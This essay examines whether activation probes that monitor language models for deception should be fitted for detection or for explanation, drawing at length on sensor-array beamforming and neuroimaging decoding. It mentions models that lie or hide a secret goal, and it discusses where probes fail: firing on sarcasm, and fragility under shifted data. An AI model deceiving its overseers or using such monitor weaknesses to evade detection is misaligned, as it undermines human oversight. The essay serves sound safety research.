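# Should activation monitors for deception be optimized for detection or for explanation?

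## The question and the argument behind it

An activation monitor is a small detector that reads a language model's internal numbers while the model runs and flags signs of deception or of help with something harmful. Google DeepMind already uses such monitors in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch attempts at cyber misuse (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Deception is harder to detect than misuse because a lie and an honest answer can use exactly the same words.

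A monitor's weights are the numbers that turn the model's internal state into a score. A developer can choose them to make the alarm right as often as possible, or to show what deception looks like inside the model. Engineers who work with sensor arrays and neuroscientists who decode brain recordings have found that these two goals generally require different weights. So a developer has to decide which goal a deception monitor's weights should serve, and how to achieve the other.

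### Activations, probes and monitors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds several thousand numbers. Researchers usually take activations from the "residual stream", the running total to which every layer adds its output.

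A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, and d is the length of both. Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, also adds a constant and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This mapping changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

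An activation monitor is a probe that scores a model's activations while the model is running. The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give the main reason to prefer the probe: the monitored model has already computed the activations, so scoring them takes little extra computation. Their own monitor, which is recurrent rather than linear and so retains information from earlier tokens, slowed the model's output by 0.6% when the monitor ran on one extra graphics processor. A second reason matters more for deception. The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a research organization, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its text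 may contain no evidence of the goal.

To fit a monitor, a developer starts with transcripts whose answers have been labeled deceptive or honest. The developer runs each transcript through the model and stores the activations from a chosen layer, often one near the middle. An optimizer then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. The penalty is small when deceptive examples score near 1 and honest ones near 0, and it grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. Since a transcript has many tokens, the developer also needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline averages over all the tokens, while Alfano and colleagues flag a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold last, on examples kept out of the fitting.

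Deception is hard to label because nobody can simply look up what a model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrow the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They train on cases where the transcript is enough to decide whether a statement qualifies, such as when an assistant contradicts a tool result it has just received. Their dataset holds 163,016 labeled transcripts. A probe trained on labeled examples may learn to detect deception, or it may learn to detect something that happened to accompany deception in those examples.

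A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both. Alfano and colleagues set their monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor.

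Researchers often compare monitors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also equals the recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so it is a poor guide for an operator who can tolerate only the lowest rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns. At a threshold that flagged 2%, it caught 56.8%.

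### The surgeon and the brain-computer interface

The clearest statement of the two aims comes from neuroscience. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) contrast two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon about to remove tissue must know where a brain function is located. A brain-computer interface, which lets a paralyzed patient communicate through brain signals, only has to infer the patient's mental state accurately. As long as it does, the patient has no reason to care how it weights the electrodes.

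Haufe and colleagues warn against giving the interface's weights to the surgeon. Even a classifier that works correctly can put large weights on channels that carry no information about the function in question, and small weights on channels that do. A surgeon who used the weights as a map could cut the wrong tissue.

When a monitor's score crosses the alarm threshold, the operator can stop the model's answer, switch the model to a safe reply or call in a slower check. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of the slower check in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a full language model. The language model then had to check fewer than 10% of cases, and the pair missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. The usefulness of all these responses depends on how often the alarm is right and how soon it comes, and the operator can carry them out without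 looking at the model's weights.

An investigator who must diagnose or repair the model needs to know what triggered the monitor. The model may have lied, or it may have recited a villain's lines from a play. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports deception probes that fire on harmless sarcasm and recital. If the model did lie, the investigator may want to change it by further training or by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to alter its behavior. Steering requires choosing a direction for that vector, and the wrong direction could change something other than the deception.

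The same people can be both operators and investigators. The Deception Team at FAR.AI wants lie detectors used in pre-release tests so that developers can find a model's failures and then correct them through training. The developers would act as operators when finding the failures and as investigators when working out what to correct.

### A model of the measurements

A simple equation shows where the aims come apart:

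x = a·s + n

For a language model, the measurement x is one activation. The latent state s is a condition of the system that we must infer because we can't observe it directly. Here, s is 1 when the model is deceiving and 0 when it is not. The vector a, which has as many entries as x, is the pattern, or the direction in which the measurements change when the latent state changes. (Array engineers call it the steering vector, but this is unrelated to steering a language model.) The background, n, is everything else that affects the activation, such as the topic, language and tone. Haufe and colleagues use the same equation, but allow for several latent states at once, and call it a forward model.

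A filter works in the opposite direction. It is the set of weights that one applies to the measurements to recover the latent state, so a linear probe's weights w are a filter. Substituting the equation into the probe's score gives

w·x = (w·a)s + w·n

The term containing s is the signal, and w·n is the background's contribution to the score. A good detector needs a large w·a and a w·n that varies little. If only the signal mattered, the best weights of a given length would point along the pattern, but keeping the variation in w·n small shifts them away from that direction.

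It can do so because the entries of an activation do not vary independently. A change of topic might raise some entries and lower others together. The background covariance records how strongly each pair of entries varies together for reasons other than the latent state. A detector can use these regularities. If two entries share the same background and only one carries the signal, the detector can subtract one from the other to remove the background and keep the signal, which gives a large weight to the entry without any signal.

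Estimating the pattern is simpler. A researcher averages the activations over the deceptive examples and subtracts the average over the honest ones. Under the equation above, this difference of means equals a, provided that the background has the same average in both groups. That condition is easy to violate. If most of the deceptive examples concern money and most of the honest ones concern the weather, the difference of means will reflect those topics as well as deception.

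### The argument in four premises

1. In a correlated background, the weights that best detect a latent state depend on the background as well as on the state.
2. The weights therefore do not describe the state. A different quantity, the pattern, does.
3. Language-model activations have such a background, and developers fit deception monitors in this way.
4. Raising an alarm needs detection, while acting on its cause needs description.

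Conclusion: developers should choose a monitor's weights for detection and obtain the description separately.

A developer can compute both the filter and the difference of means from the same labeled activations and run only the filter, so obtaining them separately need not take much extra work.

Premise 1 follows algebraically from the linear model, and array engineers worked it out long before language models existed. In the limiting case where the background is uncorrelated and equally strong in every measurement, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction, so there is no need to choose between them. The main objection is that nobody knows the true background covariance, and weights based on an estimate lose part of their advantage. For N sensors and n training samples, *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) gives the expected loss as (N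 − 1)/(n + 1) of the attainable signal-to-noise ratio.

Premise 2 adds the view that a description of a state must show how the activations differ when the state is present, and must stay the same if only the background changes. If a model deceives in the same way while working on quite different material, then under the linear model the pattern a stays the same, but the best w changes. One objection is that a pattern is itself only an association. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) showed that models of this type, taken alone, support unambiguous causal claims only when the experimental condition is a stimulus that comes before the measured activity.

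Premise 3 makes two empirical claims about whether this applies to language models, and the claim about fitting is easier to check. The earlier lie detectors that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares are all linear probes, and the standard method is logistic regression on residual-stream activations. Fitting such a probe adjusts for the background even if the developer never computes a covariance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that for two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. This is the filter obtained by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse background covariance.

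Some direct evidence supports the claim about the background, though it does not come from research on deception. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to distinguish internal states that lead a model to a correct answer from those that do not, and found that the probes' weights did not point along the difference between the two classes. The objection most specific to deception is that it may not be one latent state with one pattern, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They found that probes matched to particular types of deception were more useful than a universal one.

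Premise 4 concerns purposes, and it links what weights are to how a developer should choose them. Steering experiments partly support it. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed the model's behavior, and the better steering directions lay closer to the difference of means. The objection is that an operator may need the description too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes are fragile when the data change, and it is hard to foresee which change will break a detector without knowing what it responds to.

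## How sensor arrays detect a signal in correlated noise

A sensor array is a set of sensors, such as antennas, hydrophones or seismometers, that record the same surroundings from different positions. An unwanted signal often has the same frequencies as the wanted one, so filtering by frequency can't separate them. But signals from different places reach the sensors differently. Van Veen and Buckley (1988), in *Beamforming*, explain how a weighted sum of the sensor readings can use this difference to keep the signal from one source and suppress the others.

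A linear probe performs the same operation on an activation. The equation x = a·s + n also applies to the array, where x is the sensor readings, s is the wanted signal, a is its pattern and n is the noise. Working out which weights an array should use leads to Premise 1, that the best weights for detection depend on the background as well as on the state.

### Weights that follow the pattern

For an array, the pattern is called a "steering vector" (unrelated to steering a language model), and each entry records how strongly, and with what delay, the signal reaches one sensor. An engineer who knows the direction of the source and the positions of the sensors can often calculate the pattern before recording anything. The developer of a deception monitor has no such geometry and must estimate the pattern from labeled examples.

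Engineers call these weighted sums beamformers, and the simplest is delay-and-sum. Capon and Greenfield (1965), in *Asymptotically Optimum Multidimensional Filtering for Sampled-Data Processing of Seismic Arrays*, start with seismometers that record the same wave at slightly different times. Shifting the recordings lines the wave up, so each recording contains the same signal plus its own noise, and the pattern becomes a list of ones. Averaging the shifted recordings then keeps the signal at full strength and partly cancels the noise that differs between seismometers.

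The weights in that average are proportional to the pattern, since the entries of each are all equal. The conventional weights for other patterns, w = a/(a·a), are also proportional to the pattern a, and they pass the signal with a gain of exactly 1. An engineer can set these weights without knowing anything about the noise.

### Deriving the minimum-noise weights

Averaging helps much less when the sensors share noise, as when every hydrophone picks up the same passing ship. To do better, the engineer needs the noise covariance R, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the noise at sensors i and j, assuming the noise averages to zero. The diagonal entries are the noise power at each sensor.

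The noise in the output is w·n, and its average power is

E[(w·n)²] = wᵀRw

where E stands for the average and wᵀ is w written as a row. Making this quantity as small as possible is not enough, because setting every weight to zero would remove all the noise and the signal with it. So the engineer also requires the signal to pass unchanged:

minimize wᵀRw, subject to w·a = 1

The standard method for a problem of this kind is to introduce an extra unknown λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the point where the derivatives of

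wᵀRw − 2λ(w·a − 1)

are zero. Differentiating with respect to w gives 2Rw − 2λa = 0, so w = λR⁻¹a. Putting this into the condition w·a = 1 gives λ = 1/(aᵀR⁻¹a), and therefore

w = R⁻¹a / (aᵀR⁻¹a)

The denominator is a single number that sets the scale of the weights. Their direction comes from R⁻¹a, the pattern multiplied by the inverse noise covariance. Substituting w back into wᵀRw gives an output noise of 1/(aᵀR⁻¹a). Every real sensor adds some independent noise, so R has an inverse and wᵀRw is bowl-shaped, with only one minimum.

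Capon and Greenfield derived a version of this filter that combines readings from several seismometers at several moments. They proved that, in Gaussian noise, its output is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the signal, the value that makes the recordings most probable. Apart from scale, the Fisher discriminant is the same filter, with a and R estimated from labeled activations.

The formula reduces to delay-and-sum, w = a/(a·a), when the noise is uncorrelated and has the same power σ² at every sensor, because R⁻¹a is then a/σ². Unequal noise power is enough to make the two sets of weights differ, even without correlation, because each entry of the pattern a is then divided by the noise power at its own sensor. In general, the weights match only when multiplying a by R leaves its direction unchanged.

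### An example with two sensors

Suppose the wanted signal reaches two sensors equally, so that a = (1, 1). An unwanted source, or interferer, has the pattern (1, 0.5) and a power of 10, and each sensor adds independent noise with a power of 0.1. The noise covariance then has 10.1 and 2.6 on its diagonal and 5 off the diagonal.

Inverting the two-by-two table R shows that R⁻¹a is proportional to (2.6 − 5, 10.1 − 5) = (−2.4, 5.1). Dividing by the sum of these entries, 2.7, gives weights of about (−0.89, 1.89), which pass the signal with a gain of 1 and produce output noise of 0.47. Equal weights of 0.5 also pass the signal with a gain of 1, but their output noise is 5.68, about twelve times as much.

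The first weight is negative, although the signal reaches both sensors equally, because the interferer is twice as strong at the first sensor as at the second. Subtracting half of the first reading from the second removes the interferer and leaves half of the signal, and doubling the result restores the signal to full strength. These steps are equivalent to weights of (−1, 2), which let through no interference but amplify the sensors' own noise to 0.5. The best weights cancel slightly less of the interferer, letting through 0.03 of interference but reducing the sensor noise to 0.44.

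The signal raises both readings by the same amount, so it would be a mistake to read (−0.89, 1.89) as a description of the signal and conclude that it lowers the first reading. The first sensor is useful mainly because it measures the interferer well.

If the interferer moves so that its pattern becomes (0.5, 1), the best weights become (1.89, −0.89). Both signs flip even though the signal has not changed. Keeping the old weights would give an output noise of 21.3, nearly four times that of plain averaging. A filter fitted to one background can therefore do worse in another than a filter that ignores the background, which matters for monitors whose data change after fitting.

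Larger arrays can cancel more interferers because they have more weights to adjust. The condition w·a = 1 uses up one degree of freedom, so an array with N sensors can in principle cancel N − 1 interferers that each occupy a single direction and frequency. Van Veen and Buckley give an example with sixteen sensors and two interferers spread over a band of frequencies. Their filter's response dips sharply in the direction of each interferer, and the dip is deeper for the stronger one.

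### The matched filter

The derivation minimized noise, but a detector needs a high signal-to-noise ratio. For a signal of power P, that ratio is

P(w·a)² / (wᵀRw)

Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so the engineer can rescale them to make w·a equal 1. This fixes the numerator, so the weights that let through the least noise give the highest ratio. The maximum ratio is P·aᵀR⁻¹a.

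There is another way to reach the same weights, and it makes clearer what the inverse covariance does. Multiply the readings by R^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is R⁻¹. This step, called whitening, makes the noise uncorrelated and equally strong in every entry. It also changes the pattern to R^(−1/2)a. Since the noise is now uncorrelated and equal, the best weights simply follow the new pattern, and the score is

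(R^(−1/2)a)·(R^(−1/2)x) = aᵀR⁻¹x

Apart from scale, this is the same as the minimum-noise filter. Engineers call it a matched filter because it measures how well the whitened data match the whitened pattern.

Gravitational-wave observatories use matched filters to look for waveforms far weaker than the detector's noise. In that setting, Kennington and Black (2026), in *Gauge Theoretic Signal Processing I*, write the squared signal-to-noise ratio as

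ρ² = ∫ |h(f)|² / S(f) df

where h(f) is the signal at frequency f and S(f) is the noise power there. Steady noise is uncorrelated between frequencies, so R is diagonal and dividing by S(f) does the work of R⁻¹. A frequency with a strong signal counts for little if the noise there is stronger still.

According to the same work, one search during LIGO's second observing run used a whitening filter designed to avoid any delay, without correcting it for drift in the noise. Phase errors developed in the filtered data between updates, making the estimated sky positions of sources inaccurate, and the operators withdrew the filter.

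Capon (1970), in *Applications of detection and estimation theory to large array seismology*, derived the best detector for a known signal in Gaussian noise and found that it uses the same array filter as the minimum-variance estimate of an unknown signal. So a filter can be very good at both detecting s and recovering its waveform, even when its weights look nothing like a.

### When the assumed pattern is wrong

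The condition w·a = 1 preserves the signal only if the engineer's pattern a is correct. In the two-sensor example, suppose the second sensor is less sensitive than specified, so the true pattern is (1, 0.8). The weights optimized for the assumed pattern then pass −0.89 + 0.8 × 1.89 = 0.62 of the signal, while equal weights pass 0.90.

The difference comes from the size of the weights. An error in one entry of the pattern changes the output by that error times its weight, and cancellation requires large weights of opposite sign. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the gain is proportional to w·w, the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 4.36 for the best weights and 0.5 for equal weights.

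Independent noise at the sensors grows in the same proportion. In *Robust adaptive beamforming*, Cox, Zeskind and Owen (1987) warned that adaptive beamformers "can be extremely sensitive to slight errors in array characteristics" and proposed using this fact to measure robustness. Their measure is the beamformer's gain against white noise, which is uncorrelated between sensors. When the signal passes with a gain of 1, the white-noise gain is 1/(w·w), so large weights make it low.

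In this example, the mismatched filter weakens the signal but barely reduces how well it can be separated from noise. With the true pattern (1, 0.8) and a signal of power 1, the filter's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.83, close to the best attainable value of 0.84. Averaging the sensors with equal weights gives only 0.14. The main harm comes from setting the detection threshold for a full-strength signal, because the detector would then miss signals that arrive at 62% strength.

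### When the covariance contains the signal

That mild result depends on R describing the noise alone. A radar operator can arrange this by recording while the radar is not transmitting. In most other practical applications, as Vorobyov (2013) points out, the data used to set the weights also contain the wanted signal. The engineer then minimizes the total output power, which includes power from the signal.

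If the assumed pattern is exactly right, including the signal does no harm. The condition w·a = 1 fixes the signal's contribution to the output, so only reducing the noise can lower the total. Van Veen and Buckley note that the resulting weights are the same as those computed from noise alone.

An error in the assumed pattern removes this protection. The condition preserves only a signal with the assumed pattern, so if the real signal's pattern is slightly different, the minimization suppresses it like interference. Engineers call this signal cancellation. The effect is worse for stronger signals, because they make up more of the power being minimized.

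The two-sensor example gives a much worse result under these conditions. Suppose the true pattern is (1, 0.8) and the signal's power is 100, but we calculate the weights from the covariance of everything the sensors receive while still assuming a = (1, 1). The weights are then (−2.75, 3.75). They pass only a quarter of the signal's amplitude, and the output noise rises to 9.78. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.64, compared with 14.3 for equal weights.

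Lorenz and Boyd, in *Robust Minimum Variance Beamforming*, simulated the problem for four closely spaced antennas. The signal arrived from 127 degrees, the beamformer was set for 120, and an interferer with twice the signal's amplitude arrived from 150. They measured the ratio of signal to interference plus noise in decibels, where every ten decibels is a factor of ten in power. With the correct direction, the ratio was 26.5 decibels. A one-degree error reduced it by more than 20 decibels, and the seven-degree error reduced it to −10.5, worse than a single antenna with no beamforming.

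Even with a correct pattern, the filter can cancel the signal if the interference is correlated with it. This correlation occurs when an echo of the signal reaches the array by a second route, or when a jammer copies the signal. The filter can then reduce its output power by using the copy to cancel the original.

Unlike most array engineers, someone fitting a probe has labels. They can compute the covariance separately within the deceptive and the honest examples and then average the two, which leaves out the difference between the groups. Under the linear model, this keeps the signal out of R if the labels are correct and deception changes the activations by the same amount each time.

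### Diagonal loading

The usual remedy is to discourage large weights. Diagonal loading does this by adding a constant μ to each diagonal entry of the covariance before inverting it:

w = (R + μI)⁻¹a / (aᵀ(R + μI)⁻¹a)

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula solves the original problem with a penalty of μ(w·w) added to the output power. This is equivalent to assuming that every sensor has more independent noise than it really has. With μ = 0 the filter is unchanged, and as μ grows the weights approach a/(a·a), the delay-and-sum weights. For a linear probe, the same penalty gives a family of directions running from the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means.

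With the clean noise covariance from the first example, a loading of 1 changes the weights from (−0.89, 1.89) to (−0.30, 1.30). The share of the mismatched signal that passes rises from 0.62 to 0.74, but the output noise triples, from 0.47 to 1.41. The first weight is zero at a loading of 2.4 and positive above that, so the sign of a weight can depend on a setting the engineer chose for robustness.

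Loading pays off much more when the covariance contains the signal. The following figures are for the cancellation example, with a signal of power 100 and a true pattern of (1, 0.8):

| Loading μ | Weights | Share of signal passed | Output noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.75, 3.75) | 0.25 | 9.78 | 0.64 |
| 1 | (−2.00, 3.00) | 0.40 | 3.80 | 4.2 |
| 5 | (−0.80, 1.80) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 84 |
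| 10 | (−0.31, 1.31) | 0.74 | 1.36 | 40 |
| 100 | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.88 | 4.92 | 16 |
| Equal weights | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | 5.68 | 14 |

A loading of 5 brings the weights almost back to those from the clean covariance and raises the signal-to-noise ratio more than a hundredfold. Too little loading leaves much of the cancellation in place, and too much removes most of the noise suppression. Finding the best value in the table required the true pattern and the true noise, which the engineer doesn't have.

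Besson describes diagonal loading as one of the most popular ways to make adaptive beamformers robust, both to errors in the pattern and to having few samples. The loading level μ is awkward to choose directly, but one can choose a more meaningful quantity and let it determine μ. Cox and colleagues set a minimum gain against white noise, which directly limits w·w, and then minimize the output power within that limit. The solution has the form of a loaded filter, but Besson notes that finding the loading that gives the desired gain is not straightforward, and offers a way to build the limit into the beamformer without first finding μ.

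Lorenz and Boyd instead have the engineer specify a region around the assumed pattern that covers how wrong it could be. Their beamformer minimizes output power while requiring a gain of at least 1 for every pattern in that region. If the uncertainty is the same in all directions, this gives the loaded filter for a suitable μ. If some errors are more likely than others, the region can reflect that, which adding a single constant to the diagonal cannot do.

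In Lorenz and Boyd's four-antenna simulation, the robust beamformer reached 12.4 decibels when the assumed direction was off by seven degrees, compared with −10.5 for the ordinary beamformer. When the assumed direction was correct, the robust beamformer reached only 10.6 decibels, compared with 26.5 for the ordinary one. They think this 16-decibel loss is reasonable because errors in calibration and in the model of the array would make 26.5 decibels unattainable in practice.

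### Finding the source

Sometimes the engineer wants to know where a source is and has no use for its waveform. Looking at the weights of a good filter won't help, since they reflect every interferer as well as the source. The usual approach is to scan. The engineer calculates the pattern a(θ) for each candidate direction θ, works out the minimum-noise filter for that pattern, and records how much power the filter lets through:

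P(θ) = 1 / (a(θ)ᵀR⁻¹a(θ))

For this scan, R is the covariance of everything the array receives, including the source the engineer hopes to find. A peak in P(θ) marks a likely source. Jack Capon of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory introduced the scan for seismic arrays in 1969, and engineers still call it Capon's method.

Suppose only the interferer is present in the two-sensor example, and the engineer wants to locate it. Scanning with delay-and-sum weights gives a power of 10.08 for the interferer's own pattern, (1, 0.5), and 5.68 for the pattern (1, 1), where there is no source. Capon's method gives 10.08 and 0.47. Its map is much sharper because it uses the covariance to remove most of the interferer's power from the wrong direction.

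Capon's 1970 work applied both kinds of scan to the background noise at a large seismic array. The noise was diffuse, arriving from many directions at once, so a filter had no single direction to cancel. This helped to explain how the maximum-likelihood filter compared with simple beamforming.

Both scans use new weights for each direction and then discard them. The engineer reads the location from the pattern that produced the peak. This works because the array's geometry determines the pattern for each possible source location. Nobody has a comparable list of the patterns that deception might produce in a language model.

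## Filters and patterns in brain recordings

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings, like developers of deception monitors, usually have to estimate both the filter and the pattern from labeled examples. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from dozens of electrodes on the scalp. A researcher can train a linear classifier to tell from these voltages whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right. The classifier's weights, plotted on a drawing of the head, do not necessarily show where the brain plans movements, though they are easily read that way.

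Haufe and colleagues considered this practice widespread and offered a replacement for the map.

### Large weights on uninformative channels

Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal of interest s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in magnitude, although x₂ contains none of the signal. We can conclude from two nonzero weights only that at least one channel contains the signal.

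In a more realistic example, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The recordings come from two conditions, labeled +1 and −1. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each condition, the recordings scatter around these averages in a bell-shaped distribution with the background covariance

R = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

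where the semicolon separates the rows. The best linear weights are those of the Fisher discriminant. The difference of means is (3, 0) and the determinant of R is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

R⁻¹(3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2).

The weight of 2 comes entirely from the background. When channel 2 rises by 1, the background in channel 1 falls by 0.30/0.15 = 2 on average, so adding twice channel 2 cancels that change. This reduces the background variance in the score from 1.02 to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42. The signal stays the same because channel 2 contains none. The correlation with the label rises from 1.5/√(1.5² + 1.02) = 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 1.5/√(1.5² + 0.42) = 0.92 for the score. If the conditions are equally common, the error rate falls from 6.9% to 1.0%.

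The best weights would be (1, −2) if the covariance between the channels were +0.30 and (1, 0) if it were zero, although the brain response would be the same in both cases.

The channels can be measurements from different times rather than from different electrodes. Haufe and colleagues also describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus. It may put a large weight on the earlier activity because it uses that activity as a baseline, and a careless reader could conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus occurred.

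### Turning a filter into a pattern

A forward model such as x = a·s + n runs from the state to the measurements, and a classifier is a backward model, which estimates the state from them: ŝ = w·x. When researchers fit these models to known labels, they usually call the forward kind encoding and the backward kind decoding. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model,

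x = a·ŝ + ε

in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the estimate ŝ. This requirement puts everything that varies linearly with the score into the term a·ŝ.

A short derivation gives the pattern. Assume that x and ŝ average to zero, multiply both sides by ŝ and take the average. The remainder drops out because it is uncorrelated with ŝ, which leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ = w·x, the left side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the recordings, including the part due to the signal. Therefore

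a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

For several states at once, we can put the filters in the columns of a matrix W and the patterns in the columns of A. The same steps then give

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the estimated states. The inverse exists as long as no estimate is a weighted sum of the others. Each entry of A is a regression coefficient: it measures how much one channel changes when one estimated state rises by a unit and the others stay fixed.

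In the two-channel example, the difference between the conditions adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying Σₓ by the weights (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). Dividing by the variance of the score, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 alone.

This works for every Fisher discriminant. Write δ for the difference of means, so that w = R⁻¹δ. If the conditions are equally common, Σₓ = R + ¼δδᵀ, and

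Σₓw = δ + ¼δ(δᵀR⁻¹δ)

The expression in parentheses is a single number, so the result points along δ. The transformation has undone the multiplication by R⁻¹ and returned the difference of means, which the researcher could have computed without fitting a filter. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that fitting all the channels together improves the estimate of the state but, for this classifier, adds nothing to the interpretation beyond what a channel-by-channel comparison would provide.

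The transformation is more useful when the filter comes from another method, or when there are no labels for computing a difference of means. It shows which measurements rise and fall with the score, while the difference of means shows which ones change with the label. If a deception probe had learned to detect something else, the two results could be quite different, and comparing them might reveal the mistake.

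### Regularized and badly fitted decoders

Since the matching forward model always exists, the transformation produces a pattern even for a worthless filter. For example, the weights (0, 1) use only the uninformative channel of the two-channel recordings. Multiplying them by Σₓ gives (−0.30, 0.15), and dividing by the variance of the score gives the pattern (−2, 1). Its largest entry in magnitude is on the channel that carries the signal, and it has the wrong sign. The pattern accurately describes what varies with channel 2, but channel 2 has nothing to do with the two conditions. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how well a filter decodes new data before interpreting its pattern.

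Regularization causes a milder version of this problem. With a penalty μ on large weights, the filter is (Σₓ + μI)⁻¹δ, and multiplying by Σₓ no longer cancels the inverse. The table gives the results for the two-channel example, scaled so that the first entry is 1.

| Penalty μ | Filter | Pattern from the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2.00) | (1, 0.00) |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.20) | (1, −0.04) |
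| 1 | (1, 0.26) | (1, −0.08) |
| Very large | (1, 0.00) | (1, −0.09) |

As with diagonal loading in a sensor array, a larger penalty moves the filter toward the true pattern. Multiplying a heavily penalized filter by the covariance then moves it away from that pattern. The distortion is small here, but it could be much larger in data where a few directions have most of the variance, because the multiplication stretches the pattern along them. A researcher with labels and a strongly regularized probe should probably just report the difference of means.

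Regularization can still be a good choice for the decoder. Haufe and colleagues point out that the quality of the pattern depends on how accurately the filter recovers the state, and a penalty often improves that accuracy when there are few examples. They object only to the belief that regularization makes the weights readable. For example, forcing most weights to zero yields a short list of channels, but a filter that uses three channels may extract a state that is present in thirty. Researchers who expect the state to affect only a few channels should impose that expectation on the pattern rather than the filter.

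### Simulations and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested these claims on simulated recordings from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance, which made up 60% of the data, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements and a different random noise covariance, and compared the weights of several classifiers with the true pattern.

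The unregularized classifier's weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. After the transformation, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers. All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were stable enough across datasets that they would have been statistically significant. Repeating an experiment therefore doesn't prevent researchers from mistaking such weights for signal if the disturbance is present each time.

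Real recordings, unlike simulations, usually have no known answer to check against. EEG offers a partial substitute, because physics constrains how a small source of current inside the head can appear on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from five minutes of EEG recorded from a man resting in a parked car, then fitted a single source to each rhythm's pattern and another to its filter. The sources fitted to the patterns matched them with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Those fitted to the filters had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56, and all lay at the surface of the brain.

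The transformation is now a routine step in brain decoding. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) applied it to classifiers trained on magnetic recordings from 28 people who were choosing between familiar and new options. They kept only the size of each entry in the transformed pattern. They discarded the sign, which is meant to show whether activity in a region went up or down, because they thought that regularization and correlations between brain sources could affect it.

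Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, examined how often raw weights mislead in practice. They objected that the examples in Haufe and colleagues' paper all have weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, so that they had real noise with a known signal. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of channels that received it, from 2 to all 38, and trained two kinds of classifier.

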